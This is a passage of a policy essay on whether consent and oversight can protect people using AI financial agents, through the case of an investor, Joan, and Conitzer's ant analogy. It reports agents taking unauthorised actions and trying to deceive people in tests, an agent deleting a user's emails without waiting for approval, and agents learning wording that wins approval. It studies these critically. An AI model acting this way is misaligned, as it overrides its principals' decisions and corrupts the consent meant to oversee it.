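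Even an agent whose only goal is to carry out Joan's wishes needs to know what they are. Goodman lists this among the conditions for Warner's bill to work, and says those conditions are not yet in place. Joan's approval of 60 investments reveals very little about her wishes. It would be more useful to ask whether she would work two more years to avoid a big loss, or how much she wants to spend on her children's education. She can answer those questions without knowing any finance. If experts can check the plan, they can also check that it matches her answers, but otherwise she has to trust that it does.

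### Fixed limits

A law can forbid something without anyone's agreement, as long as lawmakers can name the harm in advance and somebody can recognise a violation. For example, it could stop agents from borrowing against a customer's home, or make banks wait a week before letting an agent move more than a tenth of a customer's savings. The bank doesn't have to know why the agent is moving the money, so limits like these should work better than most protections if nobody can follow the agent's reasoning.

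The bank should enforce these protections, because instructing the AI agent to follow them may not be enough. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people.

A very capable system might also find a harmful plan that breaks no rule on the list. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who somehow serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to ant colonies. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants couldn't have banned anteater farms, because they have no concept of a farm.

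### Reviewing the method once for everyone

An ethics committee can protect volunteers if its members are independent and able to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. One review can also serve everyone who uses the same method. If 10,000 families split the cost of the $16,000 check that Joan could hardly afford, each would pay $1.60.

Warner's draft would similarly let independent bodies certify agents, but the FTC couldn't recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider. A body could still depend on several providers together, so it might hesitate to upset them.

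If reviewers can't understand a method, they have to judge it by its results. This is common in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and a randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why.

Results are much less informative about Joan's savings, because the worst losses are rare. Suppose the method has a hidden 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything. If each year's risk is independent, the chance that it survives ten years is:

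0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

So a committee that watched this dangerous method for ten years would probably see nothing wrong. The benefit the agent promises would also be hard to confirm, because even Joan's old funds would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a large loss, compared with about 82 per cent for the new plan if the forecast is right. Watching 10,000 families instead of one wouldn't help much, because the same crash would hit them all.

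Committees could judge an agent by its results more easily if its mistakes were frequent, quick to appear and unrelated to one another. They could then try the agent with a small group first and stop if the results were bad, as data monitoring boards do in drug trials.

### Actions that the principal can't recognise

One way to keep people in control is to limit an AI system to actions they recognise. In Conitzer's ant example, humans stand in for the AI system. They have identified a deadly fungus that threatens the ants but can't explain it to them. The rule would let the humans lead an infected ant away from the colony, since ants understand being moved, but would forbid them from developing an antifungal drug, which is too far beyond anything an ant could understand. As a result, the fungus spreads and many colonies collapse.

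Conitzer also considers a case in which the humans can only inform the ants. The humans can tell them where food and predators are but cannot explain disease. Joan's agent would have the same problem if it could only answer questions and its best advice relied on ideas nobody could learn.

Limiting the agent to actions Joan recognises might not keep her safe. She knows what it means to sell one fund and buy another, but a series of such trades could still expose her to a danger she can't see. Conitzer gives the example of humans who are only allowed to move ants, but could still move them towards anteaters.

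The alternative is to let the more capable party do what the others would want if they understood. In Conitzer's version, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants' behaviour and decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for the travelling ants, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The council is divided, but human engineers build the ants a spaceship.

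Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want, because an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. The council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would follow the council's idea of what is good for ants, not the ants' own wishes. McLellan made a similar substitution, though Montgomery could understand the choice once somebody explained it. If nobody can understand the choice, the AI system can always claim that Joan would agree if she knew more, and she cannot disprove this.

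The ant analogy may exaggerate the problem for decisions like Joan's, because ants can't tell anyone what they want, while Joan knows what it means to retire comfortably or run out of money even though she can't follow the method. Conitzer accepts that people could still usefully take part in decisions if AI were only somewhat more intelligent than they are. But he doubts AI would stay at that level, and he thinks quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp. His argument is more worrying for choices that would change what people care about, or what kind of lives they could lead, than for choosing a safer way to invest.

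### When the agent can shape the answer

Joan's agreement is also less reliable if the agent can predict how she will respond. The online essay *Consent across power differentials* argues that someone with great power over another person can manipulate any sign of that person's consent, even without meaning to, and that good intentions don't remove the problem. For example, a babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different situations, so she partly chooses what the child will want when she chooses the situation.

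Joan's agent might learn that she says yes more often on Sunday evenings, or when it presents a plan as a way to protect her children. This can happen without any intent to manipulate her. If its developer trains it to make proposals that users approve, it will tend to keep whatever wording gets approval. This undermines intent alignment, because her answers are supposed to be evidence of what she wants. If the agent could get her to approve either a cautious plan or a risky one, her approval wouldn't show which she prefers.

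A week-long cooling-off period might not help much, because Joan may spend it asking the same agent questions, and an agent that knows her well could predict her second thoughts. It would be better to record her aims before the agent has a plan to promote, and to have someone other than the agent write the approval request in a standard format, though the agent would still choose which plan to show her.

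The essay suggests that the only real solution might be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, though probably no one could remove the difference entirely. It also argues that a single "yes" at the start isn't enough, because people need room to change their minds and some recourse when they notice a problem later.

### What a refusal is still worth

Joan doesn't need to understand the agent's method to say no, or to meet Millum and Bromwich's minimal standard for consent. If consent is a limited waiver, as Manson and O'Neill argue, she can let the agent trade with some of her money without giving it access to anything else. She should know the most she could lose, who profits, and how to take the decision back.

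Suppose she lets the agent manage $40,000. If the method has a hidden flaw, she can lose at most a tenth of the family's savings, even if nobody ever finds the flaw. Being able to reverse the decision also helps, but only with problems she notices in time. She can sell the new investments next year, though she may owe tax on them, and she can't recover money she has already lost.

Joan's refusal protects her only if the agent has to obey it. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that agents often use their owners' login details, so a bank can't tell an agent from its owner or refuse a request that goes beyond what the owner allowed. They want agents to have separate credentials that each cover one task and that people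 can cancel immediately. Joan's bank could then enforce her refusal whatever the agent did.

This is also the best argument for the HAI brief's rule on high-stakes actions. Asking for Joan's approval would make the agent stop and give her a chance to refuse or to offer it less money, even though her approval wouldn't show that the plan was good.

A veto is most useful when the person can safely leave things as they are. If Joan refuses, her savings stay in index funds, a reasonable place for them. But if an AI system proposed an incomprehensible treatment for her child's fatal illness, refusing could be as dangerous as agreeing, and the right to refuse wouldn't help her decide.
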